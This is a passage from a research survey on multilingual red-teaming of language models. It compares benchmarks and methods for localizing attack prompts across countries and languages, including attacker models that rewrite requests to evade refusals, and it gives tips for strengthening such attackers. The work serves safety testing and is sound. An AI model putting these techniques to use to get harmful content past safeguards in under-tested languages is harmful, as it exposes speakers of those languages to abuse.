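*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore built its requests country by country. It covers ten countries with one language each, including South Korea, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A model with web search looked for harms tied to each country's laws, institutions and recent events. Each country has 50 types of harm, half specific to it and half shared by all ten. Other models wrote requests in the local language, and attacker models rewrote these to make them harder to refuse.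 The benchmark kept the rewritten requests that succeeded against at least one of three trial targets.

Two native speakers per country, who had each lived there for at least 15 years, checked the types of harm and the plain requests and chose the best. On average, they agreed at least 92.7% of the time on each yes-or-no question, such as whether a native speaker could plausibly have written the request. Both approved more than 90% of the candidates, so the models evidently write these languages well. The annotation guidelines don't mention checking the rewritten attacks, although the paper states that native speakers reviewed every final item. A model corrected formatting errors in the rewritten attacks, including mixed-language text.

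The average attack success rate for ten leading models ranged from 34.5% in the United States to 57.0% in the United Arab Emirates. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of language from the effect of the requests, because both differed by country.

A second part of the benchmark comes closer to separating them. It consists of 1,000 everyday requests that each include a detail most local people would object to. In Türkiye, for example, many people consider it disrespectful to throw bread away, and a user might mention doing so while asking for help with something else. The models identified the problem in 49.9% of these requests, and in 83.2% of cases when the researchers put the same customs into short, direct questions.

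These were tests of target models, but attacker models probably have the same weakness. They may have learned about a custom but fail to use it without a cue. If so, listing local facts in the attacker's instructions could help even if the attacker had already learned them all.

Models detected more of the customs when the request was in English for countries with non-European languages, but when it was in the local language for countries with European ones. This is another reason to plan in English and word the messages separately, as STING does, when the attacker is weak in the tested language.

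A model built in the country is far from certain to be a better attacker. Choi and colleagues tested 27 such models, and most detected fewer than 15% of their own country's customs. Most of the 27 were much smaller than the leading commercial models, but several large ones also did poorly.

### Collecting prompts from speakers

Speakers can supply both the language and the local knowledge. The Aya red-teaming set, as Choi and colleagues describe it, contains harmful prompts that people prepared directly in eight languages. Each prompt is labelled "global" if people anywhere would recognise the harm, or "local" if the harm is tied to a place.

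These labels help tell the two deficits apart. If an attacker model's prompts match the human ones on global harms but do worse on local ones, the model probably lacks local knowledge. If they do worse on both, its language is more likely to be the problem. For a fair comparison, the attacker would have to write its own prompts for the same harms.

The Amplify Initiative collected 8,091 queries from 155 experts, or about 52 each. Experts can describe harms that a model and a web search would miss because nobody has written about them online. But even experts may not think like attackers. Cuevas and colleagues say that professional translators, for example, can struggle to imitate real disinformation because it takes psychological and social-media skill as well as fluency. Native speakers in the African-language experiment also differed greatly in how often their attacks succeeded.

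People can also rewrite existing prompts for their own culture. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes RTP-LX, a dataset with more than 1,000 such prompts for each of 28 languages. Rewriting prompts takes less invention than writing new ones, but it keeps the original topics.

A fixed prompt supplies only the first message of a conversation. The benchmarks built from templates and from country-specific harms both score a single answer, and neither would help an attacker respond when the target becomes suspicious. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest using their localized prompts as starting points for an automated attacker. The attacker would then begin in good Hausa and continue in its own Hausa, and the change might be obvious to a fluent reader.

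### Adding variety in Polish

Some methods tell the attacker what to write about but supply neither language nor local facts. One is Rainbow Teaming, which automatically produces varied attack prompts. *Rainbow-Teaming for the Polish Language* (Krasnodębska, Chrabąszcz and Kusa, 2025) adapted it to create Polish test sets, because making a model safer in English may introduce weaknesses in other languages.

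NASK's slide deck *Localizing AI Safety Developing Guard Models and Evaluation Frameworks for Polish LLMs* lists 13 types of harm and 10 writing styles, which would give 130 combinations if every type were paired with every style. An attacker model that has to cover them all can't keep writing the same prompt, as weak attackers often do.

The list doesn't help the attacker write in those styles, though. The styles include slang, wordplay and uncommon dialects, which are among the hardest things to write in a foreign language. An attacker that knows little Polish slang will probably write something bland or translate English slang word for word, and the prompt will still count as covering that combination. Similarly, an attacker given "elections" as the type of harm may not know who is standing.

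Current models probably know enough Polish for the method to work reasonably well. *PL-Guard* (Krasnodebska, Seweryn et al., 2025) classes Polish as a medium-resource language. In Hausa or Acehnese, the same list might produce prompts with 130 different labels but far fewer real differences in kind.

### When a model checks a language it knows poorly

Most of these methods use one model to check what another model wrote. The check shows very little unless the checking model is proficient in the language.

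Suppose 30% of an attacker's Hausa sentences contain a serious error, and the checking model approves 98% of the rest. The table shows what happens as the checking model gets worse at finding errors.

| Bad sentences the checker catches | Sentences it approves | Bad sentences among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 8% |
| 50% | 84% | 18% |
| 10% | 96% | 28% |

The worst checker approves the most sentences, 96%, and removes almost none of the errors. A tester who saw only that approval rate might conclude that the Hausa was excellent.

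The template system's checker rejected only about 1% of the completed harmful prompts, across languages as different as German and Yoruba. We can't tell from the approval rate alone whether Gemma writes all of them well or GPT-OSS-120B is unable to find its mistakes in some of them.

Neuwinger and colleagues used a checker from a different company, a sensible precaution that makes the checker less likely to favour its own style. This doesn't help much if both models learned Hausa from the same few web pages, because they may then make the same mistakes.

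Local facts have the same problem. If Gemma puts an organisation on the wrong side of a conflict and Gemini was trained on equally little text about it, the error will stay on the card and the system will repeat it in many prompts. In Swahili, the most common entry accounted for nearly 500 (18%) of the 2,760 local details in the training collection. A fact-check is less prone to this problem because a journalist investigated the claim before any model processed it.

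Model checks can fail even in a language with plenty of text. Neuwinger and colleagues also tried using a model to check grammar, but dropped it after auditing it in German. Most of the errors it flagged were not errors, and it sometimes introduced new ones.

Model checks can be useful. Models seem to read many languages better than they write them, so a checker may recognise a mistake that it would have made itself. Judging whether a request is still harmful also takes less skill than judging whether it sounds natural, so a model's approval of a prompt's meaning is more reliable than its approval of the style. For example, Sinanta and colleagues found that a model overrated fluency in Hitu by more than a point out of five.

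Testers could measure a checker's ability by having a native speaker write 50 good sentences and then put a realistic error into 25 of them. If the checker catches 20 of the 25 errors, its approval is useful, but if it catches only three, the tester needs a different checker. Preparing the sentences might take the speaker an afternoon, and testers could reuse them for every new model.

### What native speakers found in the template prompts

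Neuwinger and colleagues prepared a questionnaire in each of their 60 languages and asked native or fluent speakers with experience in AI safety or content moderation to rate 40 prompts. They received 15 responses, covering 11 languages. The average rating was 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit.

These are good scores, but English and German, both rated almost perfect, account for more than a quarter of the naturalness ratings. Without them, the average falls to about 4.2. French scored 3.64 and Greek 3.38, each from a single respondent. Reviewers mentioned awkward words, literal translations, unfamiliar institutions and some scenarios that made no sense. If such problems occur in French, they are probably more common in languages that Gemma knows less well.

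The audit can't confirm this because ten of its 11 languages are European and the other is Chinese. Swiss German, which has little written text, scored 4.13, but it is very close to German. Nobody rated the Hausa, Yoruba or Amharic prompts, so the high success rates for localized attacks in Hausa come from prompts that no Hausa speaker is known to have checked.

The reviewers agreed with the "harmful" label 91% of the time, but with the "benign" label on the controls only 65% of the time. Where they disagreed with the "benign" label, it was often because a softened or fictional request still seemed harmful, so a target may reasonably refuse it. A plainly innocent message, such as the one about lunch, would be a better control for measuring comprehension.

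### Cost and coverage

The number of people involved gives a rough idea of the cost. The table compares the three methods that publish enough detail.

| Study | Languages | Test prompts | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuevas and colleagues | 3 | 501 | Researchers read every prompt |
| Choi and colleagues | 10 | 5,500 | 20 native speakers helped select the material |
| Neuwinger and colleagues | 60 | 216,486 | Volunteers rated 440 prompts in 11 languages |

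Adding a language takes by far the least effort with the template system, since it needs only computing time. But its 216,486 prompts are all versions of the same 200 requests, with an average of more than 1,000 versions each. They show in detail how wording affects a target but provide little information about harms outside the original list. The 5,500 prompts from Choi and colleagues cover a wider range of subjects in each country.

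A large developer can afford two qualified native speakers per language. Choi and colleagues hired half of theirs through the freelancing website Upwork and required a degree and relevant expertise. The same requirements would leave few candidates in a small language. Recruiting can be hard even without the residence requirement, as in the volunteer audit, where 49 of the 60 questionnaires received no response.

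When the budget is limited, it makes sense to have models write the first draft and speakers of the language correct it. Anyanwu and colleagues did this in Yoruba, with a linguist correcting machine translations. Templates could reduce the cost further, because correcting one sentence would improve every prompt built from it.

Grammar limits how much work a template saves the speaker. Neuwinger and colleagues found that inserting words into a translated sentence often made it ungrammatical. In Zulu, for instance, a noun's class affects the forms of other words in the sentence, so changing one noun can require several other changes. Gemma rewrites the whole sentence to fit the new word, so a speaker who has corrected the template still needs to check at least some of the finished prompts.

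### Languages with almost no digital text

None of the automated methods can cover these languages on its own. Methods that use fact-checks need someone to publish them, methods that search the web need pages to find, and methods that use templates need a model that can translate into the language. A tester could take local knowledge from articles in a more widely spoken language of the same country, but would still need a competent writer for the prompts.

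The remaining option is speakers of the language, who could write prompts or, where people rarely write the language, say them aloud for someone to transcribe. Fifty varied prompts from a few speakers would probably be more useful than thousands from a model that can barely form a sentence in it.

Before collecting harmful prompts, the tester should ask the speakers for a few dozen harmless requests and see whether the target can answer them. If it can't, a safety test in that language would mostly measure whether the target understands the prompts, and the speakers' time would be better spent elsewhere. The tester would need to repeat this check with each new model, because it may understand a language that an earlier model couldn't.
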